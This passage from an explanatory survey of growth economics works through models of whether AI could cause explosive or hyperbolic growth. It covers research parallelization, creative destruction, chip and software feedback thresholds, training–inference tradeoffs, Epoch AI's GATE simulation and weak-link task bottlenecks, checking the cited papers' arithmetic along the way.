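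In the equations, the scarce input would then grow with output, A · L, instead of with the number of virtual researchers. An explosion would still require λ to exceed β, but using the values for technology in the whole economy rather than the higher values for software. It is unclear how soon data would become the bottleneck. A field such as mathematics, where a program can check its own results, needs far less information from the outside world than medicine does.

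### Research that has to happen in sequence

So far, slow growth has meant that ideas are getting harder to find. Some economists explain the steady growth of the past century differently. In their models β is zero, so a constant research effort sustains constant growth, but adding researchers eventually stops helping. Trammell and Korinek write this as

growth rate of A = f(R)

where f rises with research input but never exceeds some maximum. One reason for such a limit is that experiments often have to follow one another, since researchers need the result of one before they can design the next.

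Automating research then raises growth toward its maximum but not beyond it. If research effort has already grown many times over without raising growth, as this explanation assumes, growth must already be close to its maximum, leaving little room for automation to raise it. The usual estimates cannot rule this out because they measure only the ratio λ/β, which can be the same whether both numbers are high or both are close to zero.

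A fixed maximum is probably too pessimistic, because better tools let more people work at once. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes today, because they have to identify, install and test each improvement. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that effective research input equals the supply of researchers or of this technology, whichever is scarcer.

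A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI software improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, λ is 1, β is 0.5, and A initially grows by 10 percent a year. If the economy can use every AI researcher, A becomes infinite in year 20. Now suppose the number it can use at once is the limit from the start and grows more slowly than A:

| Usable researchers grow in proportion to | Outcome |
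|---|---|
| A | infinite in year 20 |
| A^0.75 | infinite in year 40 |
| A^0.5 | steady growth of 10% a year |
| A^0.25 | growth slows toward zero |

Trammell concludes that it is easier to use past data to rule out an explosion than to predict one. If software has improved more slowly than research input has grown, self-improvement on fixed inputs will not explode. If software has improved faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly parallelization technology advances, which economists have barely studied.

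AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But some training runs and experiments consist of steps that must be done in order, and more chips do not shorten them. To measure the limit, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and observing at what group size extra agents stop helping.

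### When innovations replace each other too quickly

Research also has to pay. In models of creative destruction, an inventor earns profits only until someone else invents something better. The value of an innovation is

value = yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of replacement)

Suppose an innovation earns 10 units a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the research for it costs 40 units. Firms start projects until an innovation is worth only 40 units, which happens when its chance of being replaced by a newer one is 20 percent a year, or one innovation every five years on average. Giving the economy ten times as many machines that can do research would not raise this rate, because at one innovation a year, for example, each would be worth only 9.5 units, far less than it cost.

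This is why automating research doesn't necessarily speed up growth in such models. Trammell and Korinek note that in many of them capital is already the only input to research, which amounts to full automation, and growth is still steady.

Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which AI slows growth. Every innovation takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. When machines work faster, the next innovation arrives sooner, so people who complete the second step earn profits for a shorter time and put less effort into that step. As the time between innovations approaches zero, so does the return to human research, and innovation tapers off. AI that copies products quickly could have a similar effect. A moderate threat of imitation can push leading firms to innovate, but firms have little reason to pay for developing an invention that rivals can copy immediately.

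The limit is weaker if AI makes each innovation cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost from 40 to 20 units raises the chance of replacement to 45 percent a year, so innovations arrive more than twice as often. It also applies only to research that firms fund from temporary profits. A government that funded research directly could ignore the limit, and a single firm that made every successive improvement would mostly be replacing its own products.

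### Three models that predict no explosion

Almeida and colleagues make one of the most direct arguments against an AI growth explosion. They build three models in which AI is used in research but people remain essential to it. They simulate two of the models with US data and conclude that an explosion is "not imminent".

In the first model, AI helps researchers discard dead ends, so more researchers can work in parallel. The exponent λ is no longer constant but proportional to the logarithm of the stock of AI knowledge, which grows at a given rate. Almeida and colleagues find that growth rises without limit if the number of researchers grows and collapses if that number shrinks.

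Both outcomes are extremely slow. If there are 10 million researchers and their number grows by 1 percent a year, the rate of technology growth takes about 800 years to double once it has settled on its path. If their number shrinks by 1 percent a year, the rate takes about as long to fall to zero. Counting the same researchers in millions instead of individually shortens both times to about 115 years. Because the result depends on the unit of measurement, it cannot support a forecast in either direction.

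The second model has two stocks of ideas, ordinary technology A and AI algorithms B. Each makes research on the other more productive:

growth rate of A = (B · R₁)^λ · A^(−β)

growth rate of B = (A · R₂)^λ · B^(−β_B)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. Almeida and colleagues set λ at 0.8 and try five combinations of the other parameters:

| β | β_B | Population growth | Growth of A and B |
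|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% | settles at 1.6% and 5.2% |
| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | settles at −1.6% and −5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | can run away |
| −1 | −2 | 1% | runs away |
| −1 | −2 | −1% | runs away |

The value 3.1 comes from an estimate for the US economy, and 0.4 from an estimate for semiconductors. Almeida and colleagues regard the cases in the last three rows as unlikely. They conclude that AI can make up for a shrinking population only if ideas in at least one of the two fields become easier to find as they accumulate.

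Almeida and colleagues' own equations imply a weaker condition for runaway growth. Feedback between the two fields produces it whenever λ² is greater than β · β_B. With β at 3.1 and λ at 0.8, this happens once β_B falls below about 0.21, even if ideas in AI are still getting harder to find. Even lowering β_B from 0.4 to 0.3 nearly doubles long-run growth of A, from 1.6 to 3.0 percent with a growing population. The conclusion therefore depends on the value of β_B, which they borrowed from chip research.

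The negative growth rates in the second row cannot occur. The right-hand sides of both equations are always positive, so neither stock of ideas can shrink. When the population falls, growth approaches zero but stays positive, as in Jones's "Empty Planet" result.

Almeida and colleagues then use official projections of US population growth for this century. The long-run growth rate of A falls from 0.8 to −0.1 percent, and the rate for B falls from almost 3 to −0.5 percent. With a different set of estimates (β at 0.2, β_B at 0.14 and λ at 0.1), both rates start between 0.7 and 0.8 percent and also end slightly below zero.

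But these are the rates the economy would eventually reach if each year's population growth lasted forever. When Almeida and colleagues simulate the actual path with the first set of values, growth in AI technology surges for about ten years and then slows. At the end of the century, A is still growing by 2.6 percent a year and B by 9 percent, far above the long-run rates. They treat the surge as a brief exception to their conclusion, but the next ten years matter most for judging whether an explosion is imminent.

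In the third model, AI helps researchers use existing knowledge. The larger the stock of AI knowledge is relative to ordinary technology, the lower β becomes, and it can fall below zero. Growth in AI knowledge depends only on its own researchers and its own β of 0.14, not on ordinary technology. Because there is no feedback loop between the two, AI cannot cause an explosion whatever the parameters.

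Almeida and colleagues report long-run growth in this model of about 15 percent a year, falling to −3 percent as population growth declines. Those figures are inconsistent with their equation for AI knowledge. With λ at 0.1 and β_B at 0.14, AI knowledge grows in the long run at 0.71 times the rate of population growth. Ordinary technology must grow at the same rate to keep the ratio between the two constant, so with 0.5 percent population growth, both grow at 0.36 percent a year.

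These numbers matter less than an assumption all three models share, that AI only assists human researchers and never replaces them. The models also don't let the economy buy more research with its output. In January 2024, Almeida and colleagues defended the shared assumption by describing AI that could replace human labor as science fiction. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reported that AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them and were on track to automate most AI research within a few years. If that happens, R₁ and R₂ will no longer depend on the size of the population, and projections of US population growth will be of little use for predicting how fast ideas arrive.

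## Models that combine chips and software

As in Ord's definition of AI labor, the amount of AI work in an economy is the product of a rival input, chips, and a nonrival one, software:

N = C · B

Here C is the computing power of all the chips, and B is software efficiency.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026), cite estimates that the stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. At these rates, chips grow by a factor of 3.3 a year and software by a factor of 3. If the cost of running models has fallen as fast as the cost of training them, AI work has grown almost tenfold a year.

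These models treat chips as capital, bought with output, and software as ideas, improved by research. AI can then contribute to both production and research, leading to more chips and better software. Whether growth explodes depends on how strong this feedback is.

### When output pays for research

Aghion and colleagues studied the simplest case, with one kind of capital and one kind of idea. With a constant population, the equations are:

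Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

yearly change in K = s · Y − δ · K

growth rate of A = θ · K^κ · A^(−β)

The new symbol is κ, the exponent on capital in research. The number of human researchers is constant, so it is part of θ. If λ is one, κ is the share of research tasks that machines do, just as α is their share of the tasks in production. (In the original notation κ is β, and the β used here is 1 − φ.)

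To find the condition for hyperbolic growth, follow a 1 percent rise in A around the loop. Output rises, and investment with it, until capital is back in its old proportion to output. By then K is 1/(1−α) percent higher. In research, each extra percent of K raises A until the greater difficulty of finding ideas cancels the effect, which happens when A is κ/β percent higher. One trip around the loop therefore turns 1 percent into

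κ / ((1−α) · β) percent

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents this number as the "loop gain". If it is below one, each trip adds less than the one before and growth slows toward zero. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. Growth is hyperbolic if it is above one, or in other words if

κ / (1−α) > β

Depreciation does not appear in the condition. It removes a fixed fraction of the machines each year, while the feedback adds a growing fraction, so depreciation can delay the date of infinite output but not prevent it.

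With α at 1/3, the usual estimate of the returns to research corresponds to a β of 4.5 in this form of the production function. Here is how much of research machines would have to do at that β:

| Machines' share of production (α) | Share of research needed (κ) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 300% (impossible) |
| 0.6 | 180% (impossible) |
| 0.8 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 45% |

Even fully automating research is not enough unless machines also do at least 78 percent of production. If machines do the same share of research and production, that share must reach 82 percent.

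Even if an economy passes the threshold, infinite output could be centuries away. Aghion and colleagues give an example that amounts to setting α, κ and β all at one half, so the loop gain is 2. If machines do not wear out, output on the path toward infinity grows at a rate of 7 divided by the number of years left before it becomes infinite. An economy growing by 2 percent a year on that path would be 350 years from infinite output, and its growth would not reach 30 percent a year until about 23 years before that point.

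The condition in Aghion and colleagues is correct, but the last step of their published proof is wrong. Trammell found the mistake and supplied a valid proof. In December 2025 Jones got a simpler one from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. It uses K^(1−α) and A^β as the variables instead of K and A. Without depreciation, the yearly change in K^(1−α) is proportional to A, and the yearly change in A^β is proportional to K^κ. This change of variables removes each variable's own diminishing returns and leaves only the feedback between the two.

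### Separate loops for chips and software

Chips have improved far more easily than technology in general, and a single β for all ideas cannot capture such large differences. In NBER Working Paper 35155 (May 2026), Davidson and colleagues give each field of research its own β and let progress in one field speed up the others.

Suppose AI does a fraction m_B of the tasks in software research, m_H in chip research, m_A in all other research and m_Y of the tasks that workers do in production. Let H be chip quality, meaning the computing power that one unit of output buys. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, C is proportional to H · Y in the long run, so AI work is proportional to Y · H · B. With λ at one, a 1 percent rise in AI work comes back through four channels:

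- Software improves by m_B/β_B percent.
- Chips improve by m_H/β_H percent.
- General technology improves by m_A/β_A percent. Extra output pays for extra capital, which raises output further, so the final effect on output is this number divided by labor's share of income, 0.6.
- AI also does part of the work in production. This adds 0.6 · m_Y percent to output directly, and m_Y percent once capital has caught up.

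Growth is explosive, in the sense that its rate keeps rising, if these add up to more than the original 1 percent:

m_B/β_B + m_H/β_H + m_A/(0.6 · β_A) + m_Y > 1

The first two terms are a technological loop, in which better AI improves software and chips. The last two are an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues use a β of 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research, based on how much effort past progress took. If AI did every task, the terms would be:

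| Sector | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1/1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 1/0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | 1/(0.6 × 3.1) | 0.54 |
| Production | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | 7.54 |

If AI does the same fraction of tasks everywhere, that fraction has to exceed 1/7.54, or 13 percent. The other thresholds follow in the same way:

| AI does tasks in | Threshold |
|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% |
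| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Other research and production | 65% |
| Software research only | 100% |

The 65 percent in the fourth row comes from applying the condition of Aghion and colleagues to the same numbers. Adding software and chips as separate fields therefore cuts the threshold from 65 percent to 13, and chips account for most of the reduction. If the β for chips were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 20 percent for all four sectors and 40 percent for chip research alone. If the 3.1 refers to technology that multiplies only labor rather than all inputs, the 13 percent threshold rises only to 14 percent.

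Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production, but their condition for explosive growth gives a ratio of five. The ratio is about nine when chip research is compared with other research.

Growth speeds up well before the threshold. If the population grows at rate n and AI does a fraction m of the tasks everywhere, the same equations give

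long-run growth of output = 1.54 · n · (1−m) / (1 − 7.54 · m)

With population growth of 1 percent a year:

| Tasks automated | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 67% |

Doubling the original growth rate takes 7 percent automation by this formula and 8 percent according to the column. At 13 percent automation, just below the exact threshold of 13.3 percent, growth is explosive if judged by its speed, although its rate eventually stops rising. The economy would take a very long time to reach that final rate, however, because near the threshold each trip around the loop adds almost as much as the last.

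### A singularity in six years

Software research alone reaches the threshold only when AI does all of it. With both λ and β at one, the ideas production function for software then becomes

growth rate of B = θ · N / B = θ · C

The two opposing forces in software research cancel out, so the growth rate of software is proportional to the number of chips. If the number of chips is fixed, software grows exponentially. If the number of chips doubles every seven months for reasons unrelated to software, the growth rate of software also doubles every seven months, and growth is double-exponential. Software becomes infinite at a finite date only if better software also increases the number of chips fast enough.

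In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The four terms add up to 1.33, which is enough for the model to reach a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years.

Part of the reason the date is so close is that they start from recent trends in AI, which are very fast. A simplified calculation separates the effect of starting speed from the effect of automation. If the chip stock adjusts immediately to changes in output and chip quality, the time until software becomes infinite is:

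| Tasks automated outside software | Software triples yearly at first | Software grows 20% a year at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 138 years | 833 years |
| 1% | 13 years | 78 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years | 11 years |

Building chips and factories takes time, so a model that includes this delay gives later dates. The table also supports the column's caveat that an economy only slightly past the threshold may need many decades to reach infinity.

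The result depends most on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. With 5 percent of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI work doubles a sector's output, and another millionfold increase doubles it again. If the elasticity were 0.5, no amount of AI work on those tasks could raise the sector's output by more than about 5 percent. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important. They find that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out.

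It also treats feedback as continuous, although each round of improvement takes time. In the paper for Forethought, Ord shows that this can remove the singularity altogether. Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and its yearly change equals its square. With continuous feedback, it becomes infinite after one year. Now suppose a developer releases a new version every six months, and all the progress arrives with the release:

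| Year | Continuous feedback | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.6 |
| 2 | no value | 24 |
| 3 | no value | 53,000 |

Growth still accelerates in the last column, so it remains explosive in Davidson and colleagues' sense, but capability is finite at every date. Ord proves that a singularity requires the rounds to keep getting shorter, fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If they do, even a fixed gain per round produces a singularity. This requirement matters most for chip research, which supplies two thirds of the feedback in the 13 percent threshold, because practical limits restrict how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation of chips.

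### Training once and running many copies

Developers can also make AI more productive without new ideas by using more computing power to train it. Training is a fixed cost, however many copies of the model a company then runs.

Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, work out what this implies for returns to scale. Let T be the computing used to train a model, I the computing used to run it (inference), and f(T, I) the output. They make two assumptions:

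1. Twice as many copies of the same model produce twice as much, so f(T, I) = g(T) · I for some function g.
2. Developers can trade training against inference. If they cut training by a factor x, they can keep output the same by raising inference by a factor x^c, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c).

The second assumption reflects existing techniques. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual so that it takes little compute to run, or can run a weaker model on a problem many times and keep the best answer.

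Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c). By the first assumption this equals g(1) · I · T^c, and g(1) is just a number. Therefore

output is proportional to I · T^c

An economy that doubles its chips can double both T and I, which multiplies output by 2^(1+c). Epoch AI's earlier work puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so doubling the chips would quadruple output. T^c plays the role that A plays in other models, but it depends directly on chips and not on researchers.

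A single technique can shift the balance between training and inference by a factor of about 10 to 100, and combinations of techniques rarely shift it by more than a few orders of magnitude. The result only requires the tradeoff to work while the ratio of training to inference (T/I) stays within fixed bounds, because a developer who doubles both leaves the ratio unchanged.

With c at 1, every doubling of the chips halves the computing needed per token (a word or part of a word). This cannot continue forever, because a model needs at least about one arithmetic operation to produce a token. A model that uses a trillion operations per token could go through at most 40 such doublings, and training would probably stop helping long before that. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore claim increasing returns only for some number of doublings.

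The assumption that twice the copies produce twice the output is harder to defend for the whole economy, where AI workers also need buildings and equipment. If c is 1, AI work has an exponent of 0.6 in production, and the other inputs stay fixed, doubling the chips multiplies output by 2^(0.6 × 2), or about 2.3. Output more than doubles only if that exponent is above one half. The derivation also leaves out falling prices for what AI produces, which would further reduce the gain in value.

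Erdil and Besiroglu also describe an economy in which AI makes the chips. K is the stock of chips, all output becomes new chips, none wear out, and a fraction q of them does training:

yearly change in K = (1−q) · K · T^c

yearly change in T = q · K

With c = 1, half the chips in training and both stocks starting at 1, the solution is K = (T² + 1)/2, where T = tan((t+π)/4) and t is in years:

| Year | Chips |
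|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 399 |
| 3.14 | infinite |

The feedback is weaker than in the informal explanation that comes with the model, where each doubling of K also doubles T and so raises the growth rate of K by a factor of 2^c. Training accumulates over time, and during the boom it falls behind the number of chips. Near the end, each doubling of K raises both T and the growth rate by only 41 percent. Growth is still hyperbolic for any c above zero.

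The widening gap between training and inference also eventually takes the economy outside the range where the tradeoff works. But if the tradeoff holds until T/I has fallen a thousandfold, the chip stock can grow about two-million-fold before then.

### Putting the parts together in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, combines most of these mechanisms in a simulation that anyone can run with their own numbers. Its three parts cover AI development, automation and the wider economy.

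The first part turns money into "effective compute", the product of computing power and software efficiency. Its benchmark Nvidia chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or 10^18 per dollar. Research spending raises chip quality and software efficiency through two ideas production functions, each with its own β and λ. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. If a company owns 100 chips and buys 20 more, doubling software efficiency lets all 120 do the work of 240 old chips, while doubling the quality of the new chips lets them do the work of 140.

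The second part determines what AI can do. Some tasks require larger training runs than others, so more training increases the number of tasks AI can do, while more inference adds digital workers for those tasks. Extra inference can also let a model do somewhat harder tasks. In one example, using 100 times more computing to run a model improves its abilities as much as a training run 10 times larger. The value of c in this example is 2, and *GATE* gives a plausible range of 1 to 2.

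In the third part, AI workers, people and other capital produce output, and a planner divides it among consumption, chips, research and ordinary investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. Investment in AI raises the output available for the next round.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model surges more easily than expected and that much larger investments in AI look justified. The investment result is what would be worthwhile for a planner who, in the basic version, knows in advance how AI will develop and counts every benefit to society. Real companies face uncertainty and cannot capture all the gains from their research. Optional settings add both problems, and either can reduce investment.

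The timing of full automation depends heavily on how much training it requires, which the user of the model chooses. If effective compute for the largest training runs grew tenfold a year, raising the requirement a thousandfold would delay full automation by three years. With threefold annual growth, the delay would be more than six years. Costs that rise with the speed of expansion slow the chip build-up further.

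Users also set how well AI work substitutes for human work, and whether people who lose their tasks move to the remaining ones or leave the workforce. The reality for displaced workers is probably somewhere between these two extremes.

Unlike the models with a singularity, *GATE* limits chip quality, software efficiency and total computing power, the last because computing produces heat. As chip quality and software efficiency approach their limits, the feedback through research fades. More AI work then requires more chips, as in the models where AI accumulates like machines, until heat limits the number of chips too.

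The model leaves out all technical progress outside AI, though this may not be a serious gap. In the condition of Davidson and colleagues, dropping the term for other research raises the threshold only from 13 to 14 percent. The model also leaves out data as an input, which could matter more. It measures AI progress with a single number, effective compute, so a lack of data never limits a simulated lab that has enough chips.

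## Work that AI cannot do and the speed of growth

Davidson and colleagues derive their 13 percent threshold by assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly one. If σ is lower, the tasks that AI cannot do limit total output, and it matters much less whether a model treats AI as capital, labor or ideas.

In the task economy with 800 machines, 100 workers and σ at 0.5, machines do half the tasks and output is 356. If AI can help only with that half, output can approach 400 but never exceed it, because 100 people still do the other half. This is true whether AI takes the form of more machines, AI workers that can do only those tasks, or software that makes every machine more productive. Output can exceed 400 only if AI takes over some of the people's tasks or makes people better at them.

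Economists call such tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What infinite productivity is worth

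How much would output rise if AI became infinitely good at some tasks and the rest stayed as they are? Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for this. Let Y₁ be the output of the tasks that AI takes over and Y₂ the output of all the others. With weights a₁ and a₂, and ρ = (σ−1)/σ as before, total output satisfies

Y^ρ = a₁ · Y₁^ρ + a₂ · Y₂^ρ

Under competition, the first group's share of total cost is s = a₁ · Y₁^ρ / Y^ρ, which leaves a₂ · Y₂^ρ equal to (1−s) · Y^ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the first group's term shrinks to zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. Only the second term remains:

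(new Y)^ρ = (1−s) · (old Y)^ρ

Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the economy above, machines earn one ninth of income and σ is 0.5, so the formula gives 1/(1−1/9) = 1.125, matching the rise from 356 to 400. A modeler needs only the tasks' cost share, which is available from national accounts, and not their share of all tasks, which is much harder to observe.

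Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. About two thirds of GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Here is the gain from infinite productivity at each:

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (33%) | Everything but 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 2.1 times the output |
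| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti report 18 percent for cognitive work at a σ of 0.3, but their formula gives 19 percent. Charles Jones has also stated the result as a rule of thumb, that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP, but this is right only when σ is 0.5.

The small gain from cognitive work depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The formula holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work, half the workforce if everyone earns the same wage, do nothing instead. Nor does anyone invest the extra output. Relaxing these two restrictions at a σ of 0.3 changes the answer a great deal:

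| What adjusts | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19% |
| Machines, until they are back in proportion to output | 35% |
| Displaced workers, who move to the remaining human tasks | 48% |
| Both | 169% |

The last two rows assume that a displaced programmer is as productive at, say, nursing as a nurse, which is too optimistic. But a gain of 169 percent spread over 20 years would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, so weak links, which keep the gain finite, don't by themselves make it small.

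The published version of Jones's essay appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. The journal's managing editor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist (2026), reports a 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labor, described as half of economic inputs. Replacing half of all inputs at a σ of 0.2 gives the same gain as replacing a third at a σ of 0.3, so readers cannot infer the assumptions from the 19 percent figure alone. The managing editor expects modest growth effects "for a decade or two", partly because AI cannot create land or natural resources and because organizations and politics may change slowly.

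Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks from AI even though they slow its benefits, because damage to one link can disrupt the whole chain. In the same equation, with σ at 0.3, infinite software would raise output by 0.9 percent, while losing 90 percent of software would cut output by about half. For example, someone who used AI to disable the financial system could do far more harm in a week than better financial software could do good.

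### Three versions of one economy

The formula gives a one-time gain because it fixes the set of tasks AI can do. Jones and Tonetti let that set grow in their full model. Firms automate a task once that is cheaper than hiring people. New ideas make both machines and people more productive, but machines improve much faster. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating production also automates research.

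A machine's productivity at every task it can do is proportional to A^z_K, and a worker's to A^z_L. The exponent z_L is 0.5, and z_K is 4.13 in the version based on US history. When ideas (A) grow by 1 percent a year, workers' productivity grows by 0.5 percent a year and machines' by 4.1 percent. The ideas production function has λ = 1 and β = 3, σ is 0.3, and the population grows by 1 percent a year.

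Tasks also differ in how well machines suit them. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and run the model three times, changing only the assumptions about the hardest tasks.

In one run of the model, machines have some ability at even the hardest task. Ideas accumulate, wages rise, and machines eventually become cheaper than workers at every task. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the AK model, but capital also becomes more productive over time. Because output also funds research, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

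In another run, machines can never do 3 percent of tasks. They eventually become so plentiful that the other 97 percent no longer limit output, which then grows only as fast as the work people do in the remaining 3 percent. Jones and Tonetti describe this as a low rate based on the 0.5 percent a year by which people improve, but their equations imply an even lower one. Slower output growth slows the growth of research, so ideas no longer grow by 1 percent a year, and growth in income per person eventually settles at 0.2 percent a year.

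A difference of 3 percent of tasks thus separates infinite output from near stagnation, with AI playing the same role in both runs.

In the middle, borderline case, machines have no ability at the hardest task but a little at every task just short of it. The share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Better and more numerous machines push capital's share of income down by making the tasks they do cheap, while taking over new tasks pushes it up. In the model these two effects eventually balance, and the capital share settles at about 36 percent.

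To find out whether growth explodes, follow an extra 1 percent of output around the loop, as with the "loop gain" in the simpler model of capital and ideas. It pays for 1 percent more research, which in the long run raises A by λ/β percent. Each percent of A raises output per worker by z_L percent through people and by z_K · α/(1−α) percent through machines, where α is the settled capital share. This gives Jones and Tonetti's index of increasing returns:

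index = (λ/β) · [z_L + z_K · α/(1−α)]

The term in brackets equals its value in a Cobb-Douglas economy with the same capital share, even though tasks are strong complements, because continuing automation offsets the complementarity. The index depends on σ only through the value at which α settles.

With the historical numbers the index is (1/3) · (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95. Because this is below one, income per person has a steady long-run growth rate:

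growth rate = index · n / (1 − index) = 0.95 × 1% / 0.05 = 19% a year

In the other calibration, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. This raises z_K to 9.96 and the index to 2.06, so growth explodes even though people always do some of the work.

The index of 0.95 is too close to one to be conclusive, since a capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would push it above one. The March 2026 draft prints a parameter value that would put the capital share at 41 percent and the index at 1.13. This looks like a mistake, because swapping that value with the number printed next to it gives a capital share of 36 percent, close to the 37 percent in the simulation.

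Even after the index crosses the line, output can take centuries to become infinite. Jones and Tonetti approximate the economy by the simple hyperbolic equation, with the index as its exponent c. At an index of 1.05 and initial growth of 2 percent, output becomes infinite after 1,000 years.

### What the simulations show, draft by draft

The numbers have changed with every version, so anyone who cites them has to say which one. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 in their draft of January 2026, and the middle case exploded. In the draft of March 29 they lowered it to 0.3, and the middle case with historical parameters stopped exploding. Slides that Charles Jones presented on May 1 have newer paths again, with the computer-industry version renamed "Moore's Law Everywhere". The table follows the middle case, and compares income per person with a continuation of the old trend:

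| | January draft | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pace: income in 2040 | +4% | +3% | +4% |
| Historical pace: income in 2060 | +19% | +13% | +15% |
| Historical pace: income in 2080 | +55% | +35% | +38% |
| Computer pace: growth rate in 2040 | none given | 9.6% | 13% |
| Computer pace: income in 2050 | none given | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

At the historical pace, the forecast for the next few decades is nearly the same in each draft, although the long-run result changed from explosive to steady growth. The three assumptions about the hardest tasks also give almost the same path for the first 75 years. Whether people keep 3 percent of tasks forever therefore determines the long-run result but hardly affects anyone now alive.

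The March draft's introduction puts growth at only 2.5 percent in 2075, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's income path. For income to be 13 percent above trend by 2060, growth must exceed the trend by an average of 0.3 percentage points for 40 years. If growth rises steadily from 2 percent, it must therefore pass 2.5 percent before 2060.

In the March draft's computer version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The approximation above gives 23 years from the start instead of 40 because it compresses the slow build-up of capital and ideas into a single equation. The calendar dates deserve little weight, since the simulations start in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent and the actual economy was not growing that fast. It is safer to read the result as "about 40 years after machines everywhere start to improve as fast as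 computers".

Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly". He compares it to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a desert race for them in 2005.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

If σ really is this low, output can keep growing fast only if the ceiling set by human labor rises fast too. When machines are plentiful, output cannot exceed b_L · L, where b_L is proportional to (1/(1−m))^(1/(1−σ)) and m is the automated share of tasks. If the share left to people, 1−m, falls by x percent a year, the ceiling rises by about x/(1−σ) percent a year, plus any gains from population growth and from people getting better at their work.

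Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 19 percent in 2023, a fall of 1.7 percent a year. If σ is 0.3, this raises the ceiling on output by 2.4 percent a year. For output to grow by 30 percent a year, with population growing by 1 percent and people improving by 0.5 percent, the share of tasks people do would have to fall by 16 percent a year, halving every four years. That is about ten times the past rate. The required fall is 12 percent a year if σ is 0.5 and 18 percent if it is 0.2, so the difference between plausible values of σ is small compared with the gap between the past and required rates.

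A constant x, however high, gives a constant growth rate. For growth to keep accelerating, automation itself has to accelerate. This is why Davidson and colleagues' result, that growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks, depends on automation advancing fast enough.

Tadepalli makes the condition exact for AI research with a fixed number of chips and researchers. Suppose each 1 percent rise in AI technology, A, cuts the share of research tasks left to people by c percent. The most research that people's remaining tasks allow is then proportional to A^(c/(1−σ)). Putting that into the ideas production function gives

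growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ·c/(1−σ) − β)

so growth accelerates only if λ · c/(1−σ) is greater than β. Chips impose a similar limit. If each 1 percent rise in A lets a chip do e percent more research, λ · e must also exceed β. The lower of the two exponents determines the outcome.

For example, if λ and β are both one and σ is 0.5, each doubling of AI technology would have to more than double the research done per chip and cut the tasks left to people by more than 29 percent. If σ is 0.2, the required cut in tasks rises to 43 percent.

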